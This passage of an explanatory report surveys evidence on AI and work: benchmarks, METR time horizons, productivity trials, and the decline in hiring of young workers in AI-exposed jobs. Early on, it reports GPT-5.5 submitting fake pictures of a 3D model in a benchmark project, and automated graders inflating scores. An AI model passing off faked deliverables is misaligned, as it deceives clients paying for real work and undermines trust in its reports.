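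Part of the rise by July came from a new way of running the models, in which a second AI opened the files, checked them strictly against the brief, and sent them back for correction. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, three times the limit for the other models. People had done half of the projects for $200 or less, so using AI would not save much money on many of them if it spent the full $150.

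The evaluators also tried using AI to do their grading, but 新智元 reports that the automated graders gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its true score. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model. A grader could catch this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape, so a client who can't do that might pay for the fake work.

AI scores higher on some other tests of professional work than on the Remote Labor Index. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* show a top score of 75.5 percent on investment banking, corporate law and consulting tasks that take several hours. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with experts, has a commercial interest in such tests.

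Epoch AI, a research institute, tested AI models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models scored an average of 65 percent against the institute's criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none met the standard for employees. A report that meets two thirds of its requirements may save its editor some time, but someone still has to work out what is missing.

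### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. Most of its tasks are in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

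p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. If h is 27 hours and k is 1, the model has at least an 80 percent chance only on tasks of 6.75 hours or less.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. That is 4.75 doublings since then, or one every 4.2 months on average, so growth has probably sped up, unless the new tasks give lower readings. METR explained in February (METR, 2026) that it needed harder tasks because most of those behind its original figures took people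 eight hours or less.

A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that AI can replace an employee for three days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than a regular employee because they don't know the project. A computer can also check most of the answers. When METR instead judged AI's work as a whole, success rates dropped substantially.

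The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

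Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Early models could therefore raise their time horizons from three minutes to 30 with little real progress. The best models passed 30 minutes long ago, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the latest figures.

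Horizons also look much shorter inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work with METR-style horizons at 80 percent reliability. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index of ability, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. But the gap is so large that the messiness of real work probably explains some of it.

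### What AI adds when a person uses it

AI can save time even when it often fails, provided that checking its work is quick. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries AI first and does the task alone if the result is no good. Suppose that the task takes H hours without AI, that asking for and checking the AI's work takes r hours, and that the work is usable with probability p. The expected time is then

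r + (1 − p) × H

For a seven-hour task with one hour of checking and p = 0.476, the expected time is about 4.7 hours, a saving of a third. AI saves time whenever p is larger than r/H. That threshold is one in seven here, but one in two if the task takes two hours and checking still takes one. Experts who work fast therefore have less to gain.

Early trials found large gains on short tasks. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks from their occupations, such as press releases and short reports. A random half could use ChatGPT for the second task. Those with access took 40 percent less time than the others, and graders who didn't know who had used ChatGPT rated their work 18 percent higher.

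*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents resolved 14 percent more problems per hour with the tool. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting, but this was not a randomized trial.

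Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access to it finished 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster than those without. On a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, those with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

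METR's 2025 trial with programmers is the best-known case of AI slowing people down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

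Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 percent. Most surveys about AI and productivity rely on self-reported estimates like these. The slowdown itself is less certain. The trial had so few programmers that its result was consistent with anything from a 2 to a 39 percent increase in time, and it used AI tools from early 2025.

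METR began a follow-up later that year and published the first results in February 2026, in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the original group now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less. Both results were also consistent with AI slowing them down by 9 percent.

The follow-up probably missed some of the gains, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others refused to take part. As more programmers depend on AI, it gets harder to find people willing to be in the comparison group.

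### Novices gained most in the early trials

Weaker and less experienced workers gained most in the early studies. The support tool raised the output of novice and low-skilled agents by 34 percent and did little for the best ones. Its suggestions drew on past conversations, so it may have passed the best agents' habits on to the rest. Consultants who scored below average before the trial improved the quality of their work by 43 percent, and the others improved theirs by 17 percent.

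Programming shows a similar pattern. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined the results of trials involving 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those given an AI code-suggestion tool completed 26 percent more tasks, and less experienced programmers gained more. The programmers whom METR found to be slower with AI knew their projects better than almost anyone.

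But finishing a task faster doesn't make a novice more skilled. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those who used AI were not clearly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who didn't.

The Decoder reports that people who have used Claude for longer get better results from it. That could be because they have learned how to use it, or because people who got poor results stopped using it.

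Most of these trials tested chatbots and code suggestions, with a person involved at every step. Agents that work alone for hours may help experts more, because the user has to describe a large task well and recognize a bad result.

### What people hand over

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, describes what people use Claude for. Anthropic has an AI model match a sample of conversations to the tasks in O\*NET, so that staff don't have to read them. The model also sorts each conversation by how the user works with Claude:

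- Automation covers users who give an instruction and take the result, and users who only report back errors until the result works.
- Complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation, covers users who revise a piece of work together with Claude, ask it to explain something or have it check what they have done.

On the chat website Claude.ai, complementary use made up 53 percent of conversations in February 2026, up from 52 percent in November 2025, according to PPC Land. Coding was the largest use at 35 percent. Businesses that connect their own software directly to Claude hand over more of the work. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77 percent of this use as automation, compared with about half on the website. The automated share of business use had fallen sharply by February 2026, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how the workflows were classified.

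Counting conversations is a crude way to measure work, because a request for a birthday poem counts as much as one that replaces an afternoon of bookkeeping. Sorting conversations also can't show whether users later rewrote the result or threw it away.

Anthropic (2026) began surveying its users in April. About half of roughly 9,700 respondents said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks, and 35 percent expected it to handle most or nearly all of them within a year, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). The respondents already use Claude, whereas about half of American workers hardly use AI at all.

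### From use to observed exposure

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), an Anthropic study, turned these records into a score for each occupation, called observed exposure. The score starts from the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. A task rated as exposed counts only if people also use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use counts in full and complementary use counts half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

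Take a clerk who spends half the week entering records, 30 percent writing letters and 20 percent on the phone. If Claude's users fully automate the first task, use Claude as a helper for the second and never use it for the third, the clerk's observed exposure is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65

or 65 percent. Computer programmers had the highest score, at 75 percent, and data entry workers scored 67. About 30 percent of American workers had jobs with a score of zero, among them cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. In computing and mathematical occupations as a whole, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work, but observed exposure was only 33 percent.

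A programming task can count in full even if most programmers still do it by hand, as long as enough of Claude's users automate it. A score of 75 percent therefore doesn't mean that AI does three quarters of all programming. Claude is also especially popular with programmers. If accountants prefer a rival's chatbot, their work will look less exposed than it is.

The basic score also doesn't depend on how well Claude does the task. In January 2026 Anthropic published a version that accounts for success rates. Claude succeeded less often on longer tasks, much as in METR's tests, but it still did well on large parts of the work of data entry workers and database architects.

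### Who writes the code

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, the company reported in a securities filing. *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026) included the figure in its headlines. The amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

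Together, the two figures don't prove that engineers write less code than before. If people wrote a tenth of a total that had grown 45-fold, each engineer would be writing up to 4.5 times as much code as in 2024. They almost certainly aren't, because Infobae also describes engineers increasingly directing Claude and reviewing its work instead of writing line by line. But the example shows that AI's share of code is a poor measure of the work left for people. Much of the new code may be software that nobody would have paid a person to write. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions otherwise infeasible projects to move programs to new systems.

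Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) cites Google DeepMind figures showing that AI writes most of the company's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

### Tasks taken over, shared and left to people

At the leading AI companies, AI has largely taken over typing code. Elsewhere, it has gone furthest with short, standardized work that a client can describe in a sentence and judge at a glance. Product descriptions and "About us" pages, for example, disappeared early from freelance marketplaces. Data entry is close behind, judging by its high observed exposure and Claude's success at it. Some businesses also use Claude to monitor financial markets and propose investments with almost no human involvement, according to PPC Land.

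People and AI share most other work that ends in a document, a spreadsheet or a program. A consultant may get a usable first draft of a market analysis from AI but still has to check it for wrong numbers. Customer support is also shared, at least where agents choose whether to send the replies AI suggests. How much of this work people keep depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as on the model. For example, a company may let AI answer questions about delivery times but have people handle refunds.

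People still do most of the work of finding out what a client wants, persuading colleagues and deciding which projects are worth doing. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out work that depends on talking to others, so neither measures how well AI does it. METR tested judgment by having models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check. Rewarding good decisions is much harder when their results take a year to appear.

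## Fewer young people hired in exposed jobs, 2025 and 2026

Entry-level office jobs include many short, standardized tasks that someone more senior then checks. AI does this kind of work best, so recent graduates are an obvious group to check for displacement. In August 2025 three Stanford economists reported that employment of young people in exposed occupations was falling behind, and several teams have since tested the finding with other data.

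### What the payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the original study to June 2026. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. The main sample follows a fixed set of those clients from January 2021 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The economists sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the β scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and workers into six age groups, the youngest 22 to 25.

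Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations. In the other three it grew by about 10 percent. Had exposed employment kept pace, it would have reached 1.10 times its old level, but it stood at 0.89. Since

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

it was 19 percent below where it would have been. For every 100 exposed jobs that young people held in 2022, 21 are missing by this measure. Eleven of them disappeared and ten never came into being.

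Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. For young people, growth in other occupations didn't make up for the whole loss, because 57 percent of them had started out in the two exposed groups. Their total employment fell by about 2 percent (0.57 × −11 + 0.43 × 10), while employment grew in every older age group.

This gap is the second of six facts the paper presents. The first is that AI has not caused widespread job loss. Employment rose by 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large loss of jobs among them barely changes the total.

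Third, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The paper's first version had a headline figure of 13 percent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues' November 2025 version gave 16 percent. Those two estimates allowed for changes at each employer, so they are not directly comparable with the 19 percent figure.

Fourth, the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Separations, meaning all the ways a job can end, became rarer for young workers in general after 2022, and they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. A 24-year-old who already had an exposed job was no more likely than before to lose it.

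The fifth fact comes closest to linking the gap to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how far AI use automates or complements work in each occupation. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The difference shrank steadily with age and was under 1 point for workers over 50. Complementary use was not associated with lower growth, and for workers over 40 it went with slightly faster growth.

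The sixth fact is that base pay has hardly adjusted. The records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that are also the most exposed, so they could miss some changes in pay.

### Education, interest rates and remote work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap in employment growth. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so they checked how much the gap shrinks when they compare occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table shows the gap at ages 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in percentage points of employment growth. One column uses employers followed since 2018, and the other uses employers followed since 2021.

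| Occupations made comparable on | Employers since 2018 | Employers since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for interest rates makes little difference to the fall in hiring of young people in exposed jobs, because the occupations that rates affect most, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) makes the same argument in reply to critics. But the control is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly through industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

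Remote work could hurt beginners because they learn less when their colleagues are at home. Other researchers, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work explained most of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of junior hires, but remote work did not. Since the method was the same, the different results must come mainly from the data, and nobody has settled which data are better for this purpose.

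Education is the most serious problem, because comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap by half in one sample and by more than two thirds in the other. With all three controls, the margin of error in the longer sample runs from about −19 to +3 points, which includes both the full effect and no effect.

Which estimate is better depends on why education matters. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, and if employers think recent graduates learned less, graduate jobs would suffer even without AI. In that case the smaller estimate, which removes the effect of education, is better. But if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, removing the effect of education also removes part of the effect of AI, and the larger estimate is better. The two explanations are hard to separate in the data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35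 percent graduates. There is some evidence against a purely educational explanation, since among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, the exposed ones also declined while the least exposed grew.

A general hiring slowdown is another possible explanation. People in exposed jobs often start work at 22 or later, after college, so this age group shrinks quickly when employers stop hiring graduates for any reason. But the similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree also counts against this explanation, as does a gap among 18- to 21-year-olds, although that sample is small and its figures fluctuate.

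### Trouble before ChatGPT

Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when people who could work from home kept their jobs. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The decline therefore began more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

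Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that 13 of the 30 points only undid the boom, and that this was over by November 2022. The other 17 points took exposed jobs below their position before the boom. If the boom had simply been fading, the decline should have stopped at that earlier position, but it went on for more than three years, including a period of falling interest rates. This is a good answer to the claim that the pandemic explains the whole decline, but it doesn't show that AI caused the rest, since another lasting change, such as remote work, could also have kept pushing the figures down.

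The within-company estimates have become weaker. When the economists applied the sample rules of August 2025 to the newest data, the decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 log points (roughly percent) to 5.3, which could easily be due to chance. The decline for the next fifth remained large, at 12.8. Better matching of job titles to occupations changed the result, so there is reason to trust the broad pattern more than any single number. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge this in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary for general readers, and say no single study should count as definitive.

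### Does the gap exist outside ADP's clients?

ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and 34 percent of the young workers in the sample are in professional services, information and finance, compared with 21.5 percent nationally. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data and 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey.

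The two sources nearly agree within professional services, information and finance, at 21 and 23 points. They disagree mostly in education, health care and public administration, where the government survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. New population weights may explain part of that, but most of the difference remains when the weights are changed. The 19 percent gap is best read as a figure for ADP's clients, and applying it to all young Americans would probably overstate the damage.

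Administrative records also show a decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares industries within each state. In the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI and stayed stable in the others. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) gives the figure as 12.4 percent. Most of the fall came from fewer hires. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, and finds that some shifts began around the start of the pandemic.

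The rate of hiring in those industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but that overstates the recovery in openings for graduates. An employer with 100 young workers that hires 20 a year has a hiring rate of 20 percent. If its young workforce shrinks to 88, it can return to that rate by hiring only 17 or 18 a year.

According to Tucker, hiring dropped right after ChatGPT's release. This is surprisingly early, because few employers could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within a few months. In the ADP records, the decline within companies became statistically detectable only in 2024.

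The Dallas Fed checked the Stanford finding against the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, and also found lower employment among young workers in exposed occupations. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes this mainly to fewer people going straight from outside the workforce into a job, as students do when they graduate, and little of it to layoffs.

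### The same pattern after earlier recessions

Young people have fallen behind in these jobs before. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, took today's exposure scores and applied them to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when generative AI did not exist. They used a triple difference, which extends difference-in-differences by one step. It takes the gap between exposed and other industries among workers aged 22 to 24 and subtracts the same gap among workers aged 35 to 44. The figures are changes in the logarithm of employment:

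| | 2001 and after | 2008–2009 and after | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | 0.062 | −0.090 | 0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | 0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | 0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

For the latest period the calculation is

(−0.143 − 0.082) − (0.023 − 0.069) = −0.179

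or −0.178 before rounding, a relative decline of about 16 percent. The two recessions produced declines of 15 and 18 percent. A gap of this size, in these industries and at this age, is therefore not in itself a sign of AI. It is what tends to happen when employers stop hiring.

This time the United States was not in a recession, and in 30 comparison periods outside the 2007–2009 recession the triple difference mostly lay between −0.084 and 0.083, far from −0.178. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs after both recessions but seem to have gained a few recently, though that gain is within the margin of error. Both differences fit a technology that replaces beginners, but also a long hiring slowdown in which companies keep their existing staff.

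When Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, a gap this large appeared about 12 percent of the time, so problems in particular sectors may explain some of it. In the household survey, the gap was close to zero until June 2025 and then averaged about 12 percent through September 2026. The number of young people in exposed occupations stayed flat while other young employment grew by 8 percent. Giving every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight shrank the gap to 2 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The survey estimate was also too imprecise to confirm that the gap is larger where AI automates work.

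Meng and Chen also show that the split between hiring and separations depends on whether one includes people who start and leave a job in the same quarter. Somebody who starts in April and leaves in June, for example, counts as both a hire and a separation. Separations explain most of the recent gap if such people are included, but hiring does if they are left out. They therefore can't tell whether employers are hiring fewer beginners or keeping them for less time.

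### Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't

Exposure scores don't measure whether an employer has bought any AI. Studies that observe adoption get closer to the cause, but companies that buy AI early differ from other companies in other ways too.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studies GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational companies that already stored their code with GitHub. Each company reviews its GitHub contract on a fixed schedule set before Copilot existed. Buying Copilot at that review is easier than calling in lawyers and security staff separately, so when a company adopts it depends partly on chance. A year after their review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than those still waiting for theirs.

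Companies that adopted Copilot because of their review cut quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29 percent, from about 55 people to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced engineers and departures did not change. Reviews did not affect technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or hiring of non-technical staff such as accountants afterwards, so general budget cuts are an unlikely explanation. One of the two economists works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but a company selling a coding assistant has little to gain from this result.

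This is the best evidence so far that AI itself reduces junior hiring. It covers software work at large companies through June 2025, and rejected applicants may have found jobs at smaller companies. It also shows that monthly hiring fell at companies that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7 percent of staff in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022 to wider problems that affected these companies too.

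An earlier study of the same product found the opposite. *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies with Copilot were 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire software engineers in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hires. The researchers work at LinkedIn and GitHub and followed tens of thousands of companies over six years, according to Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*. But Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters had been hiring more people each month even before Copilot existed. In a simple comparison, growth that was already under way can look like an effect of the software, and this may well explain the positive result.

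Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied jobs beyond programming. They used the online résumés of about 65 million people at more than 280,000 American companies and counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work. Adopters made up only 3.7 percent of the companies but had 16 percent of the jobs. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell behind that at other companies, by about 9 percent after six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. The gap again came from slower hiring, and juniors already on the payroll left less often than before.

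Junior employment had followed similar trends at adopters and other companies from 2015 to 2022, which makes the comparison more believable. But the comparison isn't an experiment, and a company that advertises for AI specialists may also be planning other changes.

Denmark provides the main counterexample. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official employment records, covering 11 exposed occupations such as accountant, journalist and software developer. The new version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), finds the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations as in the United States. But the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others, even where the employer also provided its own chatbot and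 training.

If chatbots were replacing Danish beginners, we would expect more replacement where employers promote chatbots. The comparison is imperfect because about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them. The records also end in December 2024, before most companies had agents that could finish long tasks alone. Encouraging people to use a chatbot may be a much smaller change than giving programmers an assistant inside their code editor.

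### Textbook knowledge and experience

Employers prefer experienced staff even though novices gained most from AI in the early productivity trials. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this is because language models learn from text, so they first acquire codified knowledge, the kind people can write down and teach, such as accounting rules or the grammar of a programming language. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little of the tacit knowledge that comes from practice, such as sensing that a client is about to leave or that a colleague's plan won't work.

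To test the idea, the economists had an AI model rate the descriptions of 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind of knowledge. Employment grew more slowly among the youngest workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and faster among older workers in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Once the comparison accounts for the share of graduates, the second result remains statistically significant but the first does not. This isn't surprising, since a degree largely certifies codified knowledge, and it means the first result adds little to what the education figures already showed.

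Hosseini and Lichtinger explain the puzzle about novices by looking at tasks instead. Suppose juniors at a law firm spend 1,000 hours a month on simple work. AI takes over 300 of those hours and helps the juniors so much that they finish the remaining 700 hours of work in 500. The firm now needs half as much junior time, and 200 of the 500 lost hours are lost because the juniors work faster. They could still keep their jobs if clients ordered more work or if the juniors took over some of what senior lawyers do.

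Junior jobs don't seem to be taking on more senior work. In job advertisements from companies that adopted AI, exposed tasks became less common in junior posts after 2023, but tasks typical of senior staff did not become more common in them. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) also starts from the overlap between what language models do and what software companies commonly give to juniors.

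Hiring may have fallen so early because employers expected AI to do junior employees' work soon, and leaving a junior post empty is cheaper than filling it and dismissing someone two years later. Hosseini and Lichtinger think employers may have held back for this reason in 2023, although they can't test it. If those employers overestimated AI, junior hiring could recover.

### Where future experts would come from

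Meng and Chen point out that companies also use junior jobs to teach beginners their routines and to find out whom to promote. Tacit knowledge is especially hard to gain outside such jobs. If companies hire fewer beginners, they will eventually have fewer experts, but the shortage will take a long time to appear.

In a hypothetical profession, employers hire 100 juniors a year. Half of them become experts after eight years and then work for another 30, so the profession has 50 × 30 = 1,500 experts. If employers cut junior hiring by 40 percent, the number of experts doesn't change for eight years. After that, 30 juniors become experts each year while 50 experts retire, so the total falls by 20 a year until it reaches 900. If employers notice the shortage in year 12 and go back to hiring 100 juniors a year, the first additional experts arrive in year 20.

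No single company has much reason to prevent this, because training a beginner costs money now and a competitor can hire the expert later. Companies in the study by Raymond and Dillon have, if anything, become choosier about experience. Their new senior engineers had about 1.3 more years of experience than earlier hires and were more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. Hiring of experienced engineers from outside fell by about 13 percent, while the number of such posts filled from within stayed the same. Companies that fill senior posts from within need juniors to promote, and they are hiring fewer of them.

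The profession may also need fewer experts in future if AI learns to do more of the work that now takes years of practice. In that case, hiring fewer graduates now would harm employers less, but it still wouldn't help the graduates they turned away. AI could help beginners learn faster, though Anthropic's trial with junior programmers suggests the opposite.

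## Layoffs and total employment, 2025 and 2026

The 19 percent gap among young workers and the losses in creative industries have hardly shown up in total American employment. Employers added 162,000 jobs in August 2026, and unemployment was 4.1 percent, lower than in almost 90 percent of months over the past half-century, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*. These totals alone can't show how AI has affected employment, so researchers compare occupations exposed to AI with other occupations.

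### What the Yale Budget Lab tracks

The Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale University, published its first study of AI and the whole American job market in October 2025. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the Lab's researchers explain what they would expect to see if AI were replacing people on a large scale.

For one thing, the mix of occupations would change unusually fast. The researchers measure this with the dissimilarity index, which adds up the changes in each occupation's share of workers and divides by two:

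½ × Σ |new share − old share|

Suppose 40 percent of people work in offices, 30 percent in care and 30 percent in construction, and the shares later become 35, 33 and 32 percent. The changes are 5, 3 and 2 points, and the index is half their total, so 5 percent of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. The actual mix has changed slightly faster since ChatGPT came out than after computers and the internet arrived. But the faster change began before AI was in wide use, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025).

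Large-scale replacement should also shrink the share of workers in highly exposed occupations and raise the share of unemployed people who come from them. Neither had happened in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. People from exposed jobs weren't staying unemployed longer either, according to the news aggregator Briefly.

The 2026 edition has data through the first quarter of that year and also compares employment in the most exposed occupations with a weighted mix of less exposed ones, a version of difference-in-differences. The lab again found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The researchers have conceded that their approach could miss small effects, though they say it would detect large ones.

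Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026. They found no significant increase compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. That remained true when they included people who wanted a job but didn't meet the official definition of unemployed. Graduates may have taken jobs in occupations less exposed to AI, which would reduce young people's employment in exposed jobs without raising unemployment.

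The tasks within occupations can also change while the mix of occupations stays steady. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to rate how exposed the tasks in 9.4 million American job postings were to AI, from January 2021 to June 2025. The average exposure of posted jobs fell during 2023 and later partly recovered. Hiring for different jobs explained 52 percent of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs explained about 39 percent. The Budget Lab can't detect these changes in tasks, such as when a paralegal job keeps its title but client meetings replace drafting. But employers can rewrite an advertisement without changing the job much, so the postings may exaggerate how much the work has changed.

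### How much job loss could go unnoticed?

A null result rules out only losses larger than its margin of error. In *How Much Labour Displacement*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculated how large a loss could go undetected in results like the Budget Lab's.

In surveys of working time from late 2024 to mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working time and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours as a result. Over the period of the Budget Lab comparison, that works out to about 0.36 hours saved for every hour spent using AI.

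As a benchmark, Meng and Chen took the case in which employers turn every saved hour into lost jobs. In a workforce of 160 million people, that would mean 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs. They write the effect on an occupation as

change in log employment = −q × share of work time spent using AI

where q is the job loss per unit of AI time. If every saved hour becomes lost employment, q is 0.36. Clerks who spend 20 percent of their time using AI would then see employment in their occupation fall by about 7 percent (0.36 × 0.20 = 0.072).

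Meng and Chen recalculated the Budget Lab comparison from the household survey. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1.3 percent more in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones, with a margin of error from roughly 5 percent less to 8 percent more. The bottom of that range corresponds to a q of 0.39, the upper bound on job loss. At the benchmark of 0.36, exposed occupations would have fallen roughly 4.6 percent behind. That is within the margin of error, so the comparison can't rule out that employers turned all the time AI saved into lost jobs.

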